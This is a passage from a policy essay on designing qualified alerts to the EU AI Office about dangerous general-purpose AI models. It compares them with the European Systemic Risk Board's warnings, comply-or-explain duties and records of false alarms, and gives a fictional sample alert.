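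The ECB must have settled on its request for plans by 31 October before the ESRB's warning was public, and very probably before the board voted. The text that the ESRB adopted on 25 June already cites the request, although the ECB's letter is dated 7 July. Buch also attached a list of guidance from Britain, Singapore, Canada, Australia and others, so the ECB had many reasons to act besides the ESRB's warning.

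The same caution applies to the FSB. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* reports the FSB's concern that these models could sharply increase cyber risks. Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to G20 ministers before their October meeting, and the FSB listed AI among its main risks that month. But Bailey had been worried about Mythos since April, so his later statements are weak evidence that the ESRB persuaded him.

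The ESRB probably widened the response. The ECB supervises banks, but the ESRB's warning also covered insurers, investment funds and market infrastructure. The supervisory authorities' July statement lists the ESRB's work among its sources, but also a European Commission action plan and publications by other agencies. Buch cited the warning when she asked banks to act immediately, which may have made her request harder to resist. So the warning seems to have supported and spread a response that would mostly have happened without it.

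The warning may have achieved least for the smaller, less well-equipped institutions that most worried the ESRB. The ECB's letter, the one demand with a deadline, went only to the large banks it supervises directly. National supervisors may have made similar demands of small banks, but the warning did not require them to.

A panel can make this kind of judgement easier by asking each recipient what it already plans to do, and writing down the answers, before sending a warning. If the AI Office had planned to question a company in May but did so in March after a warning, the panel could reasonably claim that the warning brought the questioning forward by two months.

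### What a qualified alert must contain

Article 90(3) of the AI Act requires less than a good warning needs. In the European Commission's text, an alert must be "duly reasoned" and indicate at least:

- the point of contact of the company that provides the model
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including, where appropriate, information it has gathered on its own initiative.

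| Element | ESRB warning of June 2026 | Required by Article 90(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Named model | No | In effect, through the company's contact |
| Facts and reasons | Yes, mostly in a separate analysis | Yes |
| Probability | No | No |
| Specific requested action | No | No |
| Date for a reply | No | No |
| Conditions for withdrawal | No | No |

The last item in Article 90(3) is broad enough for the panel to add everything else in the table, so the panel could adopt a fuller standard form in its own working methods without a change in the law.

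### One model or a whole class

The ESRB warned about a class of models. GPT-5.5 matched many of Mythos Preview's results within weeks, so a warning about Mythos alone would soon have been too narrow. Banks also have to fix the same flaws whichever model an attacker uses.

But nobody can restrict a whole class of AI models. The AI Office can ask one company to delay one release, so it needs to know which company and which release. Article 90 also refers throughout to "a general-purpose AI model", and an alert must include a company contact, so an alert about AI models in general is hard to fit into the form.

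The EU Scientific Panel should therefore name a model and define the dangerous capability by a test that any qualified tester can repeat. An alert might name Model K because it breaks into a specified kind of defended network in at least half of its attempts. If a competitor's model later passes the same test, the AI Office will know the concern applies to it too, and the panel can prepare a second alert quickly. If several models pass at once, the panel should send alerts about all of them together, because otherwise the company that cooperated most with testers could be the only one to suffer.

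### One recipient who must act, and others who should know

The ESRB wanted a coordinated response from AI developers, software makers, security firms, volunteers who maintain open-source programs, banks and public authorities. All of them can reduce the danger, but if a panel asks them all to cooperate, each can wait for someone else to begin.

A qualified alert avoids this because it goes to the AI Office. But the AI Office cannot repair a hospital's computers, so the panel could keep a separate list of others who need the information. The AI Office would receive the requests that only it can carry out, such as questioning the company. National cyber agencies, and the ESRB if banks are exposed, would receive a shorter notice about what to protect.

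The panel would probably have to ask the AI Office to send those notices, because Article 90 provides only for alerts to the AI Office. The article also requires the Commission to inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it uses its powers. Officials in many member states will therefore learn of any alert that leads to action, even if the public never hears of it.

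### A graded scale or a single alarm

The move from "elevated" to "severe" was probably the clearest part of the ESRB's message. Euronews used "severe" in a heading, and readers could see the direction and size of the change. The rating appears in the press release and the meeting summary, but not in the warning itself.

A scale also lets a panel express moderate concern without raising a full alarm. But it works badly if the levels have no consequences. From 2002 to 2011 the United States used five colours to show the level of terrorist threat. The level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, and ordinary people had little idea what to do differently when it rose from yellow to orange.

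An AI panel would do better with three warning levels, each tied to a request. At the lowest level, it would ask for more tests. At the middle level, it would ask the company to limit access until the tests are complete, and at the highest, to stop access while defenders make repairs. Article 90 provides for only one kind of alert, so the panel would have to state the level within the alert. The panel must also be able to change the level between meetings. The ESRB's published rating stayed at "elevated" for 86 days after the Mythos announcement.

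### Numbers or words for probability

Words such as "likely" and "could" are comfortable to write because they are hard to prove wrong. They also leave readers with very different ideas of the danger. In the 1950s, colleagues of the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent all approved a report that described a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked them what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

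The problem grows when an argument has several uncertain steps. The ESRB considers it "likely" that attackers will eventually obtain these models. It adds that the models "may" put the financial system's defences under heavy pressure, and that the damage "could" spread rapidly. Suppose one reader takes "likely" to mean 90% and the other two words to mean 50% each, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is

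0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. Another reader takes them to mean 60%, 5% and 5%:

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0015

or 0.15%. Both readings are defensible, but the first is about 150 times the second. With the earlier example's threshold of 10%, the first reader would act and the second would do nothing.

"Eventually" is just as vague. Defenders need to make emergency repairs if attackers will obtain such a model in three months, but they have time to replace old systems if it will take five years. A useful probability therefore needs a date and an event that people can check.

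A figure of 30% can look like a measurement when it is a judgement, and a company's lawyers will ask how the panel calculated it. The panel can answer these objections by giving the median and range of its members' estimates and separately stating how good the evidence is. Words and numbers together are better than either alone. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading climate reports understood phrases such as "very likely" more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside them in the sentence.

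Numbers are also less likely than words to change when people repeat a warning. The UK authorities wrote that AI's cyber skills were already beyond those of a skilled practitioner. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* weakened this to skills that "may exceed" those of practitioners "in some areas". Journalists and officials will shorten a warning, so the panel should write one sentence that includes the number and that they can copy unchanged.

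### Why finance keeps warnings secret

A warning about a bank can cause the failure it describes. Banks lend out most of their customers' deposits and cannot get the money back in a day. If customers hear that a bank is in danger, even those who think it is sound have a reason to hurry, because the first to withdraw will be paid in full and the last may have to wait. The run on Northern Rock started after the BBC reported, on the evening of 13 September 2007, that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support.

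The ESRB noted a similar danger in its analysis, that repeated disruption could lead people to move their money to other institutions or countries. But it could publish its warning fairly safely because the text named no bank, so depositors had no specific institution to leave. This vagueness served a purpose that it would not serve in an AI alert.

### Why an AI panel might keep an alert secret

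The strongest reason to keep an alert secret is that it can help attackers. If the panel disclosed that a model had found a way into a widely used hospital program, attackers would know where to look for the flaw, much as they do when a patch is released. Thieves could also learn from an alert which model is most worth stealing. The risk of driving away customers is a weaker reason for secrecy, because losing customers does not make an AI model more dangerous.

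Publicity can also seriously harm a company. Customers may cancel contracts and investors may sell, and a later correction will not bring all of them back. Some companies, though, may welcome an alert as proof of how powerful their product is. If a company's shares trade publicly, members who know about an unpublished alert may hold information that could move the price, so the panel needs a rule against trading on it. The risk of harming a company is a good reason to check the facts with it first, but not to keep a well-supported alert secret, because customers and the public also have interests at stake.

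These reasons justify a different kind of secrecy from the one banks need. Publishing a bank's name can itself do harm, so a financial authority may have to hide the fact that a warning exists. The danger in publishing an AI warning comes mostly from technical detail, which the panel can remove. The panel can usually tell the public that an alert exists, what kind of harm it concerns and how people should protect themselves, while keeping the method of attack and the names of unrepaired programs confidential.

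Keeping an alert completely secret is also risky. If the AI Office ignores it, nobody outside can ask why, and hospitals that could have protected themselves will not know to do so. But publishing everything at once informs attackers and defenders at the same time, which favours attackers if a repair takes weeks.

A sensible default would be to send the full alert to the AI Office on the first day, notify the people who need to fix the problem within two or three days, and publish a short summary after two weeks. The AI Office could ask for a delay if it named a specific flaw that still needed a patch and gave a new date. The summary should include the advice as well as the level of danger, so that readers do not learn of a severe risk before they can do anything about it. Article 90 does not cover publication, and the AI Act protects companies' confidential information, so the panel should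 agree on the procedure with the AI Office before it has an alert to send.

### A model alert

The company, model and figures in this example are fictional. The alert contains everything Article 90(3) requires, plus the additions discussed above. It should fit on one page, with test reports attached. The public summary could keep all of it except the contact details and the description of the network.

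> Qualified alert to the AI Office, 2 March 2027. Level 2 of 3: limit access.
>
> Claim: Model K, made by Example AI, can break into a defended company network without expert help. Earlier models could not.
>
> Evidence, as of 26 February: Model K scored more than 2.5 standard deviations above trend on both cyber tests the panel chose in advance. When a second laboratory tested it with its own software and new tasks, it took over a network with active defenders in 11 of 20 attempts. Nobody has tested it against a network as well defended as a large bank's.
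>
> Confidence: The median member puts the chance that the capability is real at 85%. The median member also sees a 20% chance that, if nobody acts, attackers will use Model K to cause serious damage in at least two member states by 1 September. Half the members put that chance between 8% and 35%. The evidence on capability is good, but the evidence on how many organisations are exposed is weak.
>
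> Vote: 39 of 60 members in favour. One written dissent is attached.
>
> Addressee: The AI Office. The panel asks it to notify national cyber agencies by 5 March.
>
> Company contact: Head of safety, Example AI, with telephone number and email address.
>
> Requested action: Ask Example AI to give no new customers access to Model K until independent testers have examined it, and to provide its own cyber test results by 12 March.
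>
> Reply date: 16 March. The panel asks for a written answer to each request, with reasons for any refusal, and proposes to publish a summary of this alert that day.
>
> Withdrawal: The panel will withdraw the alert if independent testers find that Model K succeeded by exploiting faults in the tests, or if it succeeds in fewer than 2 of 20 attempts on a new defended network. The panel will review the alert on 1 June in any case.

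## Obliging authorities to act or explain

The model alert includes a request for the AI Office to answer in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal, but the EU's rules on alerts do not oblige the AI Office to answer. The ESRB has been entitled to such answers since it began work in 2011, though only for some of what it issues. Its published assessments show which countries acted, which refused, and how minor the consequences were for those that refused.

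### Who has to answer the ESRB

Under Articles 16 to 18 of the ESRB's founding regulation (current text on EUR-Lex), every recommendation must include a timeline for the response, which the ESRB sets case by case. The addressee must then tell the European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' ministers meet), the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction".

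If the ESRB decides that an addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU supervisory authorities, under strict confidentiality rules. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the addressee may ask to take part in an exchange of views. The procedure has no further steps, such as a fine or an order.

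This duty covers recommendations only. A country that receives a public warning has the right to publish its views but doesn't have to respond. When the ESRB issued housing warnings in 2016, 2019 and 2021, it gave countries time to respond and published the replies, so replying became customary. The ESRB's page on its warnings mentions no such response period for the general warning of 2022 or the AI warning of 2026.

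Nobody therefore had to answer the 2026 warning, which the ESRB addressed to all institutions of the EU and its member states. An authority that thought the warning was exaggerated did not have to say so. Banks had to produce action plans only because the ECB used its own supervisory powers to demand them.

The ESRB could still follow the warning with a recommendation, and the authorities it named would then have to reply by a set date. But the regulation lists only public bodies as addressees, so AI companies and software makers would probably not have to reply. The ESRB can also address a recommendation about EU legislation to the Commission. That might be the most direct way to get an official answer on a gap in the law, such as the lack of any authority over many of the software makers whose patches banks depend on.

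### How the ESRB grades the answers

In its *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations*, the ESRB (2016) explains how it judges the replies. Each addressee fills in a form. De Nederlandsche Bank (2021), the Dutch central bank, filed one about the Dutch housing market that begins with the legal instrument, the official responsible and the level of confidentiality. A team from the ESRB's member institutions, ideally including people who drafted the recommendation, then grades the replies. At least two people assess each addressee, and nobody may grade their own country or institution.

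| What the addressee did | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Met all the requirements | Fully compliant | 1 |
| Met nearly all of them | Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Met the most important ones | Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Met some, with a significant deficiency | Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Met almost none | Non-compliant | 0 |
| Did nothing, for good reasons | Sufficiently explained | 1 |
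| Did nothing, for poor reasons | Insufficiently explained | 0 |

An accepted explanation earns the same score as full compliance. This is fair because the rule lets addressees choose between acting and explaining, but readers cannot tell from a high score alone whether anything changed.

In the housing assessments, the content of a measure counts for three quarters of the score on each request. Proportionality (whether the response suited the size of the risk) and punctual reporting count for an eighth each. The ESRB combines the scores into a weighted average and converts it back into an overall grade. A country that scores 0.9 or more is fully compliant, and one that scores between 0.65 and 0.9 is largely compliant.

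Countries heading for a low grade can add information before the General Board approves the report. If they still disagree, they can ask the ESRB to attach their objection. This process takes months. The housing replies were due in October 2022, and the report on them is dated September 2023. The ESRB still uses this method, as its *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) on sharing information about foreign bank branches shows.

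### What happened after the housing warnings

The ESRB sent its first eight housing warnings to the responsible ministers, according to its press release *European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings* (2016). Two more rounds followed, and the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) lists them all.

| Adopted | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
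| June 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| December 2021 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

Eight of the 18 countries that received a warning later received a recommendation. The wait was about two and a half years for Germany, nearly three for six other countries and more than five for Austria. None of the eight was obliged to explain what it was doing about the warning until it received the recommendation.

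A country could receive a recommendation even after acting on its warning. Finansinspektionen's *ESRB recommendation to Sweden for vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2019), from the Swedish financial supervisor, notes that the ESRB considered the measures Sweden had taken since 2016 appropriate but still asked for more.

Luxembourg acted, though slowly. When the ESRB published its recommendation in September 2019, three years after the warning, the news site Delano reported that a legal framework for limits on mortgage borrowers was still a proposal. Luxembourg's parliament passed it that December. From January 2021, the financial regulator capped new mortgages at 100% of a home's value for first-time buyers, 90% for other people buying a home to live in and 80% for landlords. The caps apply to banks, insurers and other professional lenders, so borrowers cannot easily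 avoid them by changing lender.

According to the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023), new mortgage lending fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022, but it was difficult to separate the cap's effect from the pandemic's. Luxembourg decided against limits based on borrowers' incomes, arguing that they could deepen a downturn while interest rates and inflation were rising. The ESRB thought such limits might help, but still graded the country fully compliant.

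The Netherlands refused the most contentious part of the ESRB's recommendation, which was to lower its cap on mortgages from 100% of a home's value, the level since 2018. The governing parties ruled this out in their coalition agreement because it would make buying harder for first-time buyers. The ESRB objected that house prices had risen sharply and that the government had provided no analysis showing that a lower cap was unnecessary. In the discussions that followed, Dutch officials did not dispute the ESRB's conclusions about financial stability, but they stressed that affordable housing was a priority, and the cap stayed at 100%.

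The Dutch central bank did what the ESRB asked of it. From January 2022 it made the main mortgage banks treat their home loans as riskier, which meant that they had to hold more capital against them. A third part of the recommendation, on tax and the supply of housing, also received full marks. The three parts counted equally, so the country's overall score was

(0.125 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.71

which made the Netherlands "largely compliant". The 0.125 for the refused part was the credit for sending in the form on time. In 2021, the ESRB had graded the Netherlands only partially compliant. The overall grade therefore rose although the cap had not moved, because the ESRB was now also grading the part on tax and housing supply.

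### Whether the warnings changed policy

By the 2023 report, the six countries with recommendations had acted on 13 of the 18 requests then under review. They had not acted on four, and the ESRB could not assess the remaining one. That is a respectable record, but these countries might have taken many of the same measures without the ESRB. Luxembourg had proposed its law before it received the recommendation, and the IMF was giving several of them similar advice.

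The Belgian central bank published new expectations for mortgage lenders on 23 October 2019, one month after the ESRB published its recommendation. The timing suggests some influence, although the bank had probably been preparing the text for longer than a month.

Housing market risks did not fall quickly after the warnings. The ESRB's next review, quoted in a post by Unassuming Economist (2022), covered the 11 countries that had received a warning or recommendation in 2019. The ESRB rated the vulnerabilities high in five and medium in the other six. This is weak evidence that the warnings failed, because the ESRB had chosen these countries for problems that take years to fix, and house prices rose in most of them during the pandemic.

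The ESRB's follow-up reports describe what countries did after a warning, but do not estimate what they would have done without one. A better test would compare countries that narrowly received a warning with similar countries that narrowly missed one, and count the new measures each group adopted over the next two or three years. With only 18 housing warnings, even that comparison could detect only a large effect.

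The evidence is better on the related question of whether a committee's powers matter. In a 2020 paper for the US Federal Reserve, Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang compared financial oversight in 58 countries. Countries whose financial stability committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies were more likely to use the countercyclical capital buffer. But governments that already wanted to act may have been more likely to set up strong committees. The study therefore supports giving a warning body some formal power, but cannot show how much of the effect comes from a duty to explain.

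### The British and Danish versions

Britain's Financial Policy Committee can choose to make recommendations to the two main financial regulators on a "comply or explain" basis. The regulators must then follow them as soon as practicable or explain why they have not. In June 2014, for instance, the committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of new mortgages. The regulators applied the limit from that October.

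The heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so refusing a recommendation would often have meant rejecting a decision they had helped make. The committee can also give the regulators binding directions in areas Parliament has approved, as it did in 2015 on how much banks may borrow relative to their capital. Regulators have less reason to resist a recommendation if they know a direction may follow, though the overlap in membership probably matters at least as much.

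Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, which the central bank's governor chairs, can publish an observation about a development, issue a warning about a risk, or make a recommendation for action. The recipient of a recommendation, usually the government or the financial supervisor, has three months to comply or explain why it has not.

The council also includes officials from the ministries and the supervisor, but they cannot vote on a recommendation to the government. The recommendation must include a statement from the ministries' representatives. This arrangement is sensible because the government cannot block criticism of itself, but readers still learn its first reaction.

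Danish governments have been more willing to require banks to hold more capital than to restrict borrowers. The government raised the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2.5% in two steps, in December 2021 and March 2022, in line with the council's strategy. But it declined to follow the council's June 2021 recommendation to restrict interest-only mortgages for people borrowing more than 60% of a home's value.

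The ESRB had no more success when it asked Denmark to tighten its limits on borrowers if monitoring showed that the risks justified it. Danish household debt was 241% of income in 2021, the highest in Europe, and interest-only loans made up 47% of outstanding mortgage debt. Denmark gave no answer on those limits by the deadline of 31 October 2022, and later blamed the caretaker government that followed the election of 1 November. It added nothing in further talks in March 2023, when a new government had been in office for three months.

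Given a final chance, Denmark replied that falling house prices and measures from 2014 to 2018 made new limits unnecessary. The ESRB rejected both reasons because prices had fallen only after the period under review, and the older measures were already in place when it found the risks too high. It graded Denmark "partially compliant", and Danish borrowers kept their interest-only loans.

Danish house prices later recovered without a banking crisis, so the government may have judged the danger correctly. But a reader in 2022 could not have known why it was refusing, and it gave its reasons only after the period they were supposed to cover had ended.

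### Three complaints about act or explain

The most common complaint is that the rule rewards formal compliance. The ESRB's 2024 report graded Germany fully compliant because the ESRB accepted Germany's reasons for introducing neither a cap on mortgages relative to home values nor limits based on income. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) reports that every addressee was fully or largely compliant in a separate exercise on the countercyclical buffer, so the grades revealed little.

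The grades also describe a single period. Austria brought in binding limits on mortgages in August 2022 and got full marks for them in July 2024. The limits lapsed on 30 June 2025, the day Austria's next report to the ESRB was due.

Defenders can reply that the ESRB sometimes gives more weight to results than to legal form. It had asked Belgium for legally binding limits and got only non-binding expectations from the central bank. But loans that were large relative to the home's value then became much less common, so the ESRB graded Belgium largely compliant. The explanations that the ESRB accepts can also be sound. Sweden declined to tighten its limits on borrowers because its supervisor found that most new borrowers could still pay if their finances worsened, and the ESRB could check that finding against the supervisor's loan data.

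Critics also object that refusal carries no penalty. The ESRB relies on pressure from other authorities and on publicity, and it argues on its *Recommendations* page that disclosure can help foster compliance. Publicity did not change the Danish or the Dutch government's mind, but it did get the Dutch government to admit, more or less, that it was putting first-time buyers ahead of financial stability. That is a legitimate choice for elected politicians, and voters and banks are better off knowing about it. A power to fine governments would probably also make a board of central bankers much more reluctant to criticise them.

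The third complaint is that the ESRB writes mild advice so that its addressees will accept it. Many members of the General Board run institutions that must later comply, which gives them a reason to make the requests easy to meet. The ESRB asked several countries to review the policies that encouraged heavy mortgage borrowing. The assessors checked only whether the resulting measures were heading in the right direction, not whether they were sufficient. The Dutch measures that received the top grade included ending one tax advantage for homeowners by 2049.

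The ESRB has also been lenient about deadlines. It extended one to 28 February 2014 because several countries were still working on the necessary changes (ESRB, 2014). But not all of its advice was mild, since it also asked Denmark and the Netherlands for limits that neither government wanted.

An AI panel could avoid some of these weaknesses by not averaging the responses to its requests. If it asks the AI Office to restrict access to a model, obtain test results and notify national cyber agencies, it should record the response to each request separately, so that compliance with the two easier ones doesn't hide a refusal to restrict access. The panel should also check what the company changed instead of relying on the AI Office's account.

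### The AI Office's two weeks

Article 19 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 requires the AI Office to process an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form, a much faster pace than anything in finance. If it decides not to use any of its powers over the company under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it must close the alert.

The AI Office can restart the two-week deadline by asking for more information, as it can with requests for company documents.

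Article 19 does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, either to the panel or to the public. The same regulation does require reasons in two less serious situations, when the Office refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help (Article 14) or the panel's request for company documents (Article 16). The panel is therefore entitled to an explanation if the Office refuses a request for documents supported by 20 members, but not if it closes an alert in which 31 members warn of a danger to the whole EU.

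The member states may not hear of a closed alert either. The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board only when it is about to launch a measure, not when it has decided against one. The panel would presumably at least see that its alert was closed, because the secure system for sending alerts must include a function for closing them.

| Instrument | Who must answer | Deadline | Reasons for refusing |
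|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB warning | Nobody | None | Not required |
| ESRB recommendation | The addressee | Set in each recommendation | Required |
| UK "comply or explain" recommendation | The regulators | As soon as practicable | Required |
| UK direction | The regulators | As soon as practicable | They must comply |
| Danish recommendation | Government or supervisor | Three months | Required |
| Qualified alert | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Not required by Article 19 |

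Other EU rules fill this gap only partly. The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, but a decision to close a file may not count as a legal act if it changes nobody's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but as part of each person's right to fair handling of their own affairs, and an alert concerns the public's safety and a company's model. A lawyer could argue that either rule applies, but the panel should not count on that argument succeeding.

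Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the Union. Sending alerts is one of the panel's tasks, so an alert might count as an opinion. Article 12 does not list the AI Office's answer among the things to publish.

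Outsiders have a few other ways to seek an explanation. Anyone living in the EU can request existing documents from the Commission, but not an explanation that nobody wrote down. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Members of the European Parliament can put questions to the Commission, and the European Ombudsman can criticise it for poor administration but cannot order it to answer the panel.

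### A clause that would add a duty to explain

The Commission could add the missing duty by amending its own Implementing Regulation, which requires consulting a committee of the member states but no new law from the Parliament. Five paragraphs in Article 19 would be enough:

> If the AI Office closes a qualified alert, or does not take a measure the alert requested, it shall give the scientific panel its reasons in writing within the two-week period. It may pause this period once to request more information, and the period shall resume when the answer arrives. For each requested measure it does not take, the AI Office shall state whether it disputes the facts, lacks the power to act or considers the measure unnecessary, and shall give its evidence and a date for reviewing the decision. A majority of the panel members voting may declare the reasons insufficient within two weeks. The AI Office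 shall then reply within one week and send both texts to the Board. It shall publish a summary of the alert and of its reasons within 30 days of its decision. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and may delay publication while a specific flaw remains unrepaired.

The first paragraph covers measures not taken as well as closed alerts. Otherwise, the AI Office could avoid explaining itself by sending the company one routine letter. Under the second, outsiders would know whether the AI Office disagreed with a warning or was unable to act on it, which was hard to know about financial authorities before 2008. The review date would oblige the AI Office to revisit its reasons, which nobody had to do with Kohn's. The last paragraph would limit delay. If a question asked on day 13 took a week to answer, the decision would move to day 21 instead of day 34.

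A duty to act or explain should create little extra work for the AI Office, though the Commission would probably raise this objection first because the Office's evaluation unit is small. An alert needs 31 votes, so alerts should be rare, and the AI Office already has to evaluate each one before closing it. The Commission also does something similar in competition cases, where it must tell a complainant why it sees insufficient grounds to act and let the complainant respond.

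Confidentiality is a better objection, but it applies mostly to the public summary. The panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, and the AI Office could send them its full reasons through the same secure system that carries the alert. If a short public summary would reveal too much, the Office could publish only the number of alerts received and closed, and the ground for each refusal.

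The Commission's lawyers may worry more about the courts. After a serious attack, victims could cite the AI Office's reasons for closing an alert as proof of negligence. A company facing restrictions could point to a rival whose model the AI Office had left alone. Officials who fear this will write as little as possible, and no clause can fully prevent that. Requiring them to choose among three grounds would at least produce one clear statement. A written record could also protect the AI Office by showing that a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

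Two weeks may also be too short to reach a firm view about a new model, but the clause does not require one. If the AI Office is unsure, it can demand information from the company, tell the panel that it has not yet decided on the stronger measures, and set an early review date. That would be a good answer and far more useful than not replying.

Under this duty, the AI Office could still refuse every request, as the Dutch government refused to lower its cap, but it would have to say why. The panel would therefore still be a group of advisers, although the Commission might also say that the duty would turn them into the AI Office's supervisors.

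The AI Office could promise in writing to answer alerts this way without waiting for an amendment. The panel should ask for that promise when no alert is pending and no company has a stake in the reply.

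## False alarms, withdrawn warnings and keeping score

Suppose the AI Office acts on an alert, a company delays a release, and a year later nothing bad has happened. The company will probably call the alert a false alarm. It may be right that the danger never existed, but the delay may also have prevented the harm, or the harm may still come. Outsiders may be unable to tell which is true for years.

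### The ESRB's general warning of September 2022

*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022) was the ESRB's first general warning, adopted seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It describes three risks as severe: financial strain on companies and households, a sharp fall in asset prices, and weaker loans and profits at banks. All three might happen together and make each other worse. The ESRB wrote that "tail-risk scenarios", meaning unlikely but very damaging events, had become more probable since the start of the year. It did not say how probable they were, what would count as one, or by when one might happen.

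The next day brought a shock outside the EU, when the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts and investors sold its bonds, known as gilts. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, three times more than in any earlier period of similar length. Many pension schemes held gilts through funds that used borrowed money. As prices fell, these funds had to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by 14 October. The ESRB published its warning on 29 September, a day after the purchases began.

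In March 2023 three American banks collapsed, and the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. European bank shares fell more than 20% from their earlier highs but recovered within a year. The ESRB's *Annual Report 2023* found no contagion to the EU.

| Severe risk named in the warning | What happened in the EU by early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Strain on companies and households | Growth fell from 3.4% in 2022 to 0.4% in 2023, but employment held up |
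| Sharp fall in asset prices | Bond markets were volatile and commercial property lost 8.9% in a year, but share prices rose in 2023 |
| Weaker loans and profits at banks | Profits rose strongly, and the share of bad loans fell to a historical low of 1.9% |

Christine Lagarde, the ESRB's chair, assessed its warning after 14 months in *The European Systemic Risk Board's first general warning one year on* (2023). She counted the gilt crisis and the American bank failures as signs that the asset-price risk had partly materialised. She acknowledged that the risks had not all materialised at the same time and that EU banks were more profitable than at any time in the past decade.

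A critic would reply that both of her examples happened outside the EU and had local causes, while the EU's own banks did the opposite of what the ESRB had feared. A defender could point out that the ESRB had described how falling prices cause losses and then cash shortages, which is roughly what happened to the British funds. The defender could add that a rare event can become more likely and still not happen.

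The case that the warning prevented a crisis is weak. Lagarde found its exact effect hard to pinpoint but still called it "impactful", without naming a decision it had changed. The ESRB's annual report mostly gives other reasons for the calm. Europe avoided energy shortages because of a mild winter, government spending and lower consumption. Banks' capital grew mainly because they kept more of their profits. EU banks also relied less than the failed American ones on a small group of large, uninsured depositors. Several countries did make their banks build up larger buffers, but some had begun before September 2022.

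The ESRB assesses risks over three years, so September 2025 would be a fair deadline for the warning. That date passed without a systemic crisis in the EU. The ESRB seems to have understood how a market panic could spread but overestimated the danger to EU banks. The warning is hard to score more exactly because it gave no defined event, probability or date that could clearly prove it wrong.

### A credit signal in Canada

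The credit-to-GDP gap is easier to score because the BIS sets a threshold and a time limit. In March 2018 Aldasoro and colleagues reported that this gap and a measure of debt payments were both "flashing red" for Canada, China and Hong Kong. Canada's gap was 9.6 percentage points in June 2017, just above the threshold of 9, so the warning would count as correct only if a banking crisis began within three years, by mid-2020.

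Canada had no banking crisis by then, and has had none since. In July 2025 the IMF (2025) called its financial system strong and well regulated. CTV News reports that the Bank of Canada also found the system resilient, despite American tariffs. The signal was therefore a false alarm by the BIS definition, but the reason is less clear.

The gap may have been misleading from the start. *Recent Evolution of Canada's Credit-to-GDP Gap* (Duprey, Grieder and Hogg, 2017), a Bank of Canada staff note, put it at 7.6 points. The BIS figure differed mainly because it included the debts of government-owned companies, which the state backs. A fall in oil prices from 2014 had also widened the gap by weakening GDP.

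Another explanation is that the government acted in time. By March 2019 Canada's reading had fallen a good deal, and HuffPost Canada's *Has Canada's economy dodged a bullet?* (2019) credited measures to cool household borrowing. Those measures may be part of the explanation but are unlikely to be all of it, because Duprey and colleagues had found that companies, not households, were the reason the gap had recently widened.

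The crisis might also have been late. The gap often gives a signal five to seven years before a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues score such a signal as wrong, but argue that it has still correctly identified a weakness. The seven years from June 2017 ended in June 2024 without a crisis. Household debt is still high, so one may yet come. But almost any country will have a crisis if the wait is long enough, so a warning deserves credit for being right only if it said when the crisis would happen by.

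The measurement problem seems the best explanation for Canada's false alarm, but a false alarm would not have been unusual even with perfect data. As a rule of thumb, Aldasoro and colleagues put the chance of a crisis after a signal at around 50%. Duprey and colleagues report that 74% of episodes with a gap above 10 were not followed by a banking crisis.

China, whose gap was 16.7 points, is harder to score. The state took over a troubled regional lender, Baoshang Bank, in 2019, and large property developers defaulted from 2021, but the biggest banks kept working. Someone who had not defined "banking crisis" beforehand could count this as a crisis or not.

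### What repeated false alarms do to trust

The fear behind the story of the boy who cried wolf is that people stop listening. American tornado warnings are a good place to test it, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three quarters are false. Researchers call this share of warnings the false-alarm ratio. (It differs from the false-alarm rate used earlier for financial indicators, which is the share of quiet periods with an alarm.)

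In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio in the area each one struck. After controlling for other differences, such as tornado strength, they estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Tornadoes may be harder to forecast in places where they are harder to survive, such as those where many strike at night, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this.

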